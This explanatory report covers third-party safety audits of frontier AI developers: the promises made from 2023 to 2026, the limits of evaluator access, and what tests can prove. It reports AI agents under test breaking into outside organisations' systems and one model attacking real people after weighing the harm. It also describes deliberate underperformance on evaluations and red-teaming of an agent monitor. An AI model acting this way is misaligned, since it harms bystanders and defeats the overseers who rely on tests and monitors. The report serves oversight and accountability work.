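# Third-party safety audits of frontier AI developers: what was promised, what was delivered, and how compliance can be verified

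## What a third-party safety audit is and why outsiders ask for one

In a third-party safety audit, an outside body examines an AI developer's models, conduct or claims against stated questions or criteria and reports a conclusion. Most calls for such audits concern frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Outsiders have tested some of these companies' models since 2023. Since September 2026 there have also been promises to let outsiders examine the companies themselves.

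### What the developer knows and others do not

A developer knows how it trained a model, which dangerous abilities turned up in its tests and which safeguards failed. A customer sees the product, while governments and rivals also see whatever the company publishes, mainly the system card, a report on tests and safeguards released with the model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), such public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds in other settings, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding.

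Fuller publication would narrow the gap but not close it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Companies benefit from secrecy, so this argument deserves some suspicion, but it is hard to dismiss because a full account of how a model's safeguards work would also help people defeat them. Brundage and colleagues accept the argument and expect public information to become less useful over time. Companies may run their most dangerous systems only in-house, and a more capable model may deliberately underperform in a test.

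The company also has a stake in what it reports. It decides whether a model is safe enough to release, earns money from the release, and loses ground to rivals if it waits. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early, and add that close-knit teams can stop voicing doubts even without such pressure. Outsiders are poorly placed to correct either problem. Most experts in frontier safety work at the companies that build the models, according to a 2026 Fortune commentary supporting a US bill on independent oversight.

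Other industries have faced the same problem and often addressed it late. The United States made approval of new medicines before sale mandatory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Outside audits don't always prevent scandal, though, as Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors and still collapsed. For AI, Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by British and American government institutes found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This is evidence that outside testing helps, but it comes from companies that had agreed to the tests.

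### The parts of an audit

The terms used to describe audits are not settled. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true, "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a model or an organisation, and "assessment" for either or both. They define an audit as a rigorous assessment based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The companies use these terms more narrowly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, uses much the same wording in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

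Under the companies' definition, the evaluator studies a model and mostly starts from a claim the developer has made. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, the evaluator also studies how the company uses AI internally, protects its secrets, and makes decisions about safety. They include the company because a model can do harm without ever going on sale.

Whatever the label, an audit has six parts, and each can vary a good deal.

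| Part | How it varies |
|---|---|
| Who examines | A nonprofit, a government institute, a consultancy |
| What they examine | One model, one safeguard, or the company's decisions and records |
| Against which criteria | The evaluator's own questions, the company's published rules, a law or an outside standard |
| On what evidence | The public product, an unreleased model, internal documents, interviews with staff |
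| Who reads the conclusion | The company, its board, a regulator, the public |
| What follows from it | Nothing, a repair, a delayed release, a penalty |

Without set criteria, an evaluator can describe what it found but cannot say whether the company passed. An evaluator that judges against such criteria is properly called an auditor, but much of the work called auditing uses no set criteria.

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for audit evidence. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper places the best audits of early 2026 at level one, so even these relied heavily on the developer's information. It says levels three and four are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational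 reasons.

### Four activities under one name

Model evaluation, in which testers measure what a model can do or tends to do, is the most common of the activities that people call an audit. The best-practice document of NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, describes capability evaluations as tests of a model's performance on certain tasks, using formats such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Other evaluations test for bad tendencies. The work can be modest, as it was when SecureBio tested Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for the test before release. SecureBio got four and cut the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, describes 20 business days or more as often necessary. Even 20 days of such testing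 would not have shown whether OpenAI had followed its own rules, because the tests examine the model and not the company's conduct.

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that with a chatbot this can mean misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. The target can also be something other than a model. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR staff member had carried out a similar exercise at Anthropic, published in March. A red team can prove that a vulnerability exists, but finding none proves much less, because the result depends on the attackers' skill and the time they had.

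In a compliance review, the examiner compares what a company did with what the law or its own safety framework requires. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. The examiner relies on records, decisions and the memories of staff. METR used similar evidence to review an Anthropic risk report from 2025. METR reported that Anthropic supplied unredacted internal materials, answered written questions and made key employees available for interview. But METR was assessing the risk report, Anthropic's written argument about the dangers of its models. A full compliance review would also test whether Anthropic had followed its rules. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside examinations of governance and safety culture were comparatively rare at the end of 2025.

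An incident investigation works backwards from something that has already gone wrong. According to The Decoder's summary, METR has proposed that such investigations ask which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards switched on, whether the AI agents deceived anyone, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The best-known example, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), involved six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The investigators had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) notes that the investigators rated these agents' judgement well below that of human researchers.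 Their report is better read as a first account of the facts than as a finding on the root cause.

A company can truthfully say it has had an outside audit after any one of the four, but a clean result in one is not evidence about the other three.

### Who does the work

The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate that NPR obtained from Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for legislation on independent verification. These are the names that recur:

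- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center in 2023, measures how far AI systems can act on their own and reviews companies' risk reports.
- Apollo Research tests for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage by models, as its page Apollo Research's *Scheming research* shows for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that evaluates models; its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group.
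- SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology.
- Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, campaigns for independent audits and works on standards for them. Miles Brundage founded it after seven years leading policy research at OpenAI, as The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* recounts.
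- The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models before release, by agreement with the developers.
- Accenture, a commercial consultancy, evaluates Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty. It also has a separate partnership with Anthropic to promote the company's tools to businesses.

Many people who argue for audits work for organizations that carry them out. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, for example, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. They have an interest in the case they make, though that does not make it wrong.

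### Why the matter became urgent in summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing, according to Fortune (2026). The case for outside scrutiny now rested on what companies might fail to notice as well as what they might conceal. Anthropic later reported that its Claude models had got into the real systems of outside organisations during tests, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions. On 3 September the lead sponsors of state AI safety laws called the reports a "warning shot" in New York State Assembly's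 *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Later that month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring evaluators inside their companies, and the White House announced a voluntary accord that includes outside auditors. The industry's largest companies were now asking for help from evaluators who had worked in what CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) calls a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry.

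### Six questions for any audit promise

The evaluators responded with their own terms. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on independence, access, publication and protection from retaliation. The letter is a negotiating position, and the companies can turn its signatories away. Its conditions and the disputes of the following two months yield six questions to ask about any promise of an audit.

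1. Who chooses the auditor? At Anthropic and OpenAI the companies do, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* points out. Anthropic has compared its scheme with bank supervision, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), but in banking the regulator sends the examiner.

2. What may it see? Access can stop at the finished model or extend to training data, internal messages and the records behind a decision. Anthropic gives METR roughly the access of its own risk staff, but Reuters lists three things that remain off limits: customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. The open letter makes an exception only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

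3. When? Evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, the head of policy at Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR. A serious finding in the last of those days leaves the developer a choice between delay and release with a known fault.

4. Whom may it talk to? Staff know where the weak points are. Under the terms that Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI in November, an assessor must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others. The question is a sore one there: two employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October told CNBC that they believed their communication with evaluators was the reason. OpenAI disputes this and says they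 broke its rules on sensitive information.

5. What may it publish? In 2025 OpenAI printed contract excerpts that required its written approval before an evaluator published anything. Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's findings, though it can still demand redactions, the removal of specified information, within narrow categories. METR may say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. SecureBio, which has a lower tier of access at Anthropic, still needs the company's approval to publish.

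6. What happens if the company breaks the promise? The open letter has no condition on this; it says only that terms like its own should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". No law required third-party evaluations when NPR surveyed the field in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objected that they fell short of the stronger pledge its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made in September. He made the objection in a newsletter.

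## What developers have promised about outside scrutiny

Most of the early promises about outside testing came at the request of governments.

### Promises made with governments, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House, including internal and external red-teaming of their models for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security. They promised external red-teaming "drawing on independent domain experts". The commitment covered all major public releases of models more powerful than the best then available. It was more definite than much of what followed because it tied testing to a release, which anyone can see. But a company could have satisfied it by hiring a single expert, and the companies would write the test reports they promised to publish.

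At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the governments and companies present agreed to work together on testing new frontier models before and after release, according to the chair's statement on safety testing. The statement set no deadline for access and did not require companies to delay a release until a government had finished its tests. Because it was the British chair's summary of a discussion, it is also hard to attribute its promises to specific companies.

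Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They committed to external red-teaming for severe and novel threats, but only to "work toward" sharing information. Finally, they promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the safety framework and the company's adherence to it, which a company could do by saying that no outsider takes part.

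The Seoul text also contained a much firmer promise, that each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. In its statement on that summit, Anthropic welcomed the commitments of more than 16 companies to follow such plans. But Anthropic, which was making voluntary promises itself, was in effect already arguing that they would not be enough. It said governments needed to enforce the plans' transparency and help ensure that serious risks were measured, including by third-party evaluators.

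In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. They cover testing of the companies' models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Unlike the Bletchley statement, these agreements name both sides, so it is clear which companies agreed to give access and to whom. But the institute announced them without releasing their texts, and the announcement does not specify how long before a release the access begins or what the institute may publish about a bad result.

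A US executive order of June 2026 asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports; an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. A month may be too short for some tests, but anyone who knows when access began and when the model was released can check whether a company allowed it.

### Outside review in the companies' own frameworks

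Alongside these joint promises, each company wrote its own safety framework. Companies revise these documents often, so the version matters.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows the company to use external evaluators if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a dangerous capability. Meta's February 2025 framework mentions outside experts mainly as contributors to the company's work on how a catastrophe might happen. xAI's August 2025 framework allows the company to show unredacted safety information to qualified outside red-teamers or government agencies. All four companies kept the decision on outside scrutiny for themselves, so an outsider who sees no such scrutiny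 cannot conclude that any of them broke a promise.

Anthropic has promised more in its framework. In the version from October 2024, Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its main procedural commitments. The rewritten version of February 2026 requires outside review of Anthropic's risk reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers must see the report with few or no redactions and respond to it publicly. An outsider can check whether such a review exists, provided Anthropic also discloses when those circumstances have arisen.

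### The pledges of 12 September 2026

Anthropic went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), about slowing the industry down. Amodei asked every frontier company to grant "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and gave METR as an example. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access to its internal systems. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Their work would cover the training process as well as finished models. Amodei wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now."

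Under the arrangement described in the essay, the evaluators would also have desks, entry badges, company computers and direct access to employees, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that their access would match that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

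That comparison makes the pledge easier to check than most, at least from inside, because an evaluator at Anthropic can find out whether a colleague can open a file that it cannot. Outside readers depend on the evaluator to tell them, so how much of the rest of the pledge they can check depends on what the publication terms allow the evaluator to disclose.

Those terms were still open to negotiation. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and it later gave up any veto over METR's findings. The essay had not defined "sensitive" information, and evaluators may need information that a company considers a trade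 secret in order to judge a risk.

The essay also does not specify how many evaluators there will be or who will select them. It describes the access as "ongoing", while Amodei's own post on X, which *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026) reproduces, promises "permanent, employee-level access". "Permanent" is the stronger word, and an evaluator whose contract ran out without a successor could fairly quote it. Amodei did not promise every evaluator the same access. According to Reuters, Anthropic has since set up three tiers, and only the top one is employee-like.

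Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. This is a compliance review, which goes well beyond testing a model. But it checks the company only against its own claims, so a precaution that Anthropic never claimed to take would fall outside it. Infobae makes the related objection that the pledge lets others verify what Anthropic does but does not slow Anthropic down. Amodei would accept the distinction, since he presents embedded evaluators as the means of verifying later agreements on pace, which depend on other companies and on governments.

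Sam Altman replied on X the same day. He agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", called "having independent evaluators with employee-like access" a great idea, and wrote "we will do the same". He added that OpenAI would have more to share soon.

"The same" can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, Altman promised only independent evaluators with employee-like access. On the wide reading, he also accepted Amodei's other terms, including direct access to staff and publication without editorial control. The grammar favours the narrow reading, because the words directly follow the phrase about access. OpenAI moved closer to the wide reading when it later said that assessors should have "editorial independence", as The Indian Express reports. Even on the narrow reading, the standard is the access an employee has. In November, OpenAI offered its four chosen assessors "some of the same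 internal resources our researchers use", as quoted by Mowshowitz. That is a smaller promise than "employee-like" access, by an amount that depends on which resources OpenAI withholds.

Elon Musk, who leads xAI, also responded that day, with "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he outlined no specific policy. His remark was not a promise by xAI about evaluators, so xAI cannot be held to it as one.

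### The White House Accord of 29 September 2026

Seventeen days after the essay, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and according to the National Law Review it fits on one page. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

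The companies agreed to four layers of "controls and audits", most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
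2. An internal checking team. The company empowers a team to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside examiner. The company partners with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. A board committee. An independent committee of the company's directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside examiner, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

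Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, welcomed "multiple layers of audits and reviews". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the day's terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Basu's description is closer to the text than Zuckerberg's, because three of the four layers are made up of people inside the company or on its board.

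The outside layer depends heavily on the words "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer builds a monitoring system to read one in every hundred actions of its AI agents. If it does, the system operates as intended, and an examiner could report that without asking whether one in a hundred is enough. Amodei's essay also describes a broader task for the examiner than the accord does, including reporting incidents and checking the company's wider safety commitments.

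The National Law Review notes that the accord also sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and doesn't require the results to be published or reported to anyone beyond the board. Nor does it specify what the committee must do about a serious finding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor; the companies will instead meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes of a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. The gap she points to is real, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from an accreditation rule.

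The National Law Review calls these omissions understandable in a short voluntary agreement, and argues that a requirement to have effective controls and independent testing may remain useful longer than detailed technical rules. This is a good reason to leave out test methods, which change quickly, but not to leave out a deadline for the outside assessments. By contrast, an executive order that Trump issued on the day of the signing gives the government 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", according to Business Standard.

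In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord had "advocated similar steps across the industry". The steps are only loosely similar, because the accord's four layers include neither employee-like access nor evaluators who work inside the company. Amodei's outline for legislation in the same essay lists "testing and auditing" and "embedded evaluators" as separate principles. A company could therefore comply fully with the accord and still fall short of what Amodei and Altman promised on 12 September.

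### The six questions put to each promise

In the table, "open" means the published wording does not answer the question. For the agreements with the US institute, the published wording is the announcement. The table uses the versions of the frameworks described above.

| Promise | Who chooses the evaluator? | What may it see? | When? | Whom may it talk to? | What may it publish? | What if the company breaks the promise? |
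|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Open | New models above the 2023 frontier; depth open | Around major releases | Open | Open; the company publishes its own report | Open |
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Governments take part in the testing; details open | New frontier models; depth open | Before and after release | Open | Open | Open |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Open | Open | Open; outside results count "as appropriate" | Open | Open; the company explains the role of outsiders, "if at all" | Open |
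| Agreements with the US institute, August 2024 | The agreement names the institute | Major new models; depth open | Before and after release; notice open | Open | Open | Open |
| Anthropic's framework | Anthropic | The risk report, with few or no redactions | In certain circumstances | Open | A public review | Open |
| Frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | The company | Mostly open | When the company sees a need | Open | Open | Open |
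| Amodei's essay, 12 September 2026 | Open; METR is an example | What the company's own risk teams see | "Now", and "ongoing" | Employees, directly | Its conclusions, minus sensitive information | Open |
| Altman's reply, 12 September 2026 | Open | What "employee-like access" covers | Open | Open, unless "the same" includes it | Open, unless "the same" includes it | Open |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Open; the company finds its own partner | Controls, monitoring and detection; depth open | Open | Open | Open; the board committee receives the reports | Open |

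Only Amodei's essay covers conversations with staff. The last column is empty in every row. The accord's signatories acknowledged that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but none of them proposed a consequence for a company that does not carry them out.

### Wording that an outsider can check

An outsider can check a promise if it is clear in advance what would count as breaking it. Many of the phrases above are too vague for that. "Work toward" has no end point, so a single meeting on the subject would satisfy it. "As appropriate" lets the company decide whether the duty applies, usually without telling anyone what it decided. "Partner with" describes only a relationship, so a signed contract would satisfy it before the evaluator had examined anything.

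A checkable promise specifies what will be done, by when, and who will see the result. In Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework by the summit in France. When the summit came, observers could name the companies that had missed the deadline, though the published frameworks varied greatly in what they committed companies to. Specific numbers also make promises easier to check. The public can tell that SecureBio got less time than agreed to test Astra only because the two sides had settled on a number of days. If they had agreed on "adequate time", people could only argue about whether the time was adequate.

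The accord names the board committee as the reader of the evaluator's report. This improves on the promises of 2023, because a director who has received a bad report cannot easily claim ignorance later. But customers, regulators and rival companies will not see the report unless someone chooses to release it. Without its release, they cannot tell a company that received a critical report from one that never hired an evaluator.

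Companies have legitimate reasons for loose wording. They can't foresee every model, and a qualified evaluator may not be free when they need one. OpenAI's phrase "when available and feasible" reflects how few evaluators there are. But a company could keep such an exception and promise to announce and explain each release that had no outside testing. Outsiders could then count the exceptions and judge the reasons.

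The accord's clause on the outside examiner could gain an act, a date and a reader without growing much longer. One possible version, with dates chosen for illustration, is this:

> By 31 March 2027, and every six months after that, the company will publish a report by an outside evaluator on the controls listed in its safety framework. The evaluator will state whether and how it tested each control, and whether the control met the target set in the framework. On the day of publication, the evaluator will send the full report to the independent board committee and to CAISI. The company may remove only trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. The evaluator will mark each removal and list any access the company refused.

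On 1 April 2027, a journalist could check whether the report had been published. Anyone could compare it with the safety framework to see which controls the evaluator had skipped, and CAISI could confirm that it had received its copy. These checks do not require access to the company or prescribe a testing method that might be out of date within a year.

Even with the new wording, people would still argue about what counts as a trade secret, although marking each removal would show which passages were in dispute. An outsider would still have to trust the evaluator's competence, and the company could set its targets low. It could also drop a weak control from its framework shortly before the evaluator arrived, and only someone who had kept the earlier version would notice.

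## What evaluators need to see and what their tests can prove

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how an evaluator's access limits what an AI audit can establish. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the whole model, including its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and uses the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside audits of the leading companies' private models had relied almost entirely on black-box access.

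*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides these categories more finely. It treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, because a company can provide plenty of one and little of another. It also lists several kinds of black-box access that differ a good deal in what they reveal. Casper co-wrote this paper too, so it extends the 2024 argument but does not independently confirm it.

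### From the public product to the chain of thought

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, and the test shows what an ordinary user can get from it. But the product usually includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers. If it refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the evaluator doesn't know whether the model is unable to answer or has been prevented from answering. Limits on the number of queries may also leave too few results for any statistical conclusion. Evaluators who test only the public product can't find its dangers before users have access to it.

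Access to an early checkpoint lets evaluators test a model before release, when the company can still delay or repair it. But Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly during the last 20 business days before release. Brundage and colleagues point out that even if the model stays the same, a new tool or a looser filter can change the risk. A result from a checkpoint therefore supports a claim about the released product only if someone has established how the product differs from the checkpoint.

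A version of a model without refusal training, often called "helpful-only", answers requests that the public version would refuse. If the company also switches off the filters, the evaluator can distinguish what the model cannot do from what it has learned to refuse. This gives a better estimate of the harm a user could do after getting around the safeguards, as users of earlier models have repeatedly done. Testing this version doesn't measure how hard the safeguards are to get around, so the evaluator has to test the protected version as well.

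The chain of thought can show why a model did something. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. The researchers simulated the incident with several models and read their full reasoning. Depending on the model, they found that it had considered the harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which it went ahead with the attack. From the outputs alone, they could not have told whether a model had overlooked the harm or had considered it and carried on.

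Reasoning text is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. Casper and colleagues note that models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match what produced those decisions, and a model can also act on something it never writes down.

### Changing the model and opening it up

Fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains the model further, can bring out abilities that prompting does not. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on a small open model from Meta. They applied eight methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge, then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal states. The most successful removal method cut the model's score on a test of such knowledge from 70% to 26%, close to what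 guessing would score. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the weights or internal states raised it to 66%.

Most users of a closed model cannot alter its weights, but an evaluator can still use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what they may later achieve by prompting. Che and colleagues found that attacks on the model itself helped to predict how well prompt attacks would do, and that fine-tuning usually recovered more ability than prompt attacks did. The evidence comes from small models, and fine-tuning shows only that an ability can be brought out, not whether the model would use it unasked.

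An evaluator with access to a model's weights and internal states can search for failures much more efficiently, because it can calculate how a small change in the input would shift the output. It can also examine what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model flatters its users' political views. Prompting can only produce sample conversations, which may or may not look biased. Finding no detectable trace of the user's politics in the model's internal states would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to them.

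However, the methods for reading a model's internal states are still immature. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some of five models to underperform on purpose, and another team had to work out which. Using prompts and internal states, the second team classified one model correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, although training brought out the full ability of every underperforming model. The exercise was small, and because its models had been built to deceive, it is mainly relevant to cases where the developer is dishonest. But it shows that white-box access alone is not enough to establish whether a model is underperforming on purpose.

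*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box access, treating it as the necessary minimum because it gives direct evidence about the system under audit and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position once the claim being tested is specified. An evaluator with access only to the product can show that it gives dangerous advice by finding one bad answer, but needs much deeper access to show that a model cannot give such advice.

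### Looking beyond the model

Training data can help explain what a model may have learned and where a fault came from. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An evaluator can also check whether its own test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score may reflect memorization. Disclosure can range from a list of excluded topics to controlled searches of the data itself. Logs and records of computing power can show whether the company trained a model it did not mention. Neither data nor logs show how a finished model behaves, so they can supplement tests but not replace them.

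Evaluators need internal documents and access to staff to check claims about the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer has many systems, including special versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An accurate audit of the best-known model can therefore miss a riskier system. Internal records can show which systems exist and who approved their use, and staff can explain whether colleagues follow the written procedure. But the company wrote the documents, and employees may be mistaken or cautious, so an evaluator that suspects concealment also needs records that the company could not easily alter.

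Draft EU rules would give evaluators access to almost all of this. The AI Act mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to comments from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that supports the change, the draft specifies that these include weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a provider gives its own employees. The last of these resembles the "employee-like access" that Anthropic promised in September.

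### The four AI Assurance Levels

Besides access, Brundage and colleagues' scale covers how long an audit lasts and how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Evidence | Example of a conclusion it could support | What it would still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with chain of thought and the option of switching off filters; some documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
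| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, internal safety arguments, interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, the training data, internal safety communications, authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
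| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels describe confidence in a conclusion, favourable or not. A level 3 audit could establish very firmly that a company's safeguards are poor. The main change from level 1 to level 2 is that the auditor stops relying on the company's statements and bases its conclusions mostly on evidence it gathered itself. Level 4 borrows from arms control and is meant for a reader who assumes the company will cheat, such as a government deciding whether a rival country is keeping an agreement on AI.

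Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1, which the best audits had reached by then, as the minimum for frontier AI. They set level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and thought it could be ready by early to mid-2026. They suggested early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, but only as possibilities that depended on prompt investment. They described their cost figures as very uncertain.

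A company can meet some of the higher levels' requirements by granting permission in a contract, but auditors also need methods, which are harder to obtain. At level 2, for instance, auditors are supposed to use model internals to help investigate deliberate underperformance, which the second team in Taylor and colleagues' exercise could not do reliably. A company could therefore grant everything in the evidence column and still not receive the assurance that the level is meant to provide.

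### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses. The probability that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record with 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

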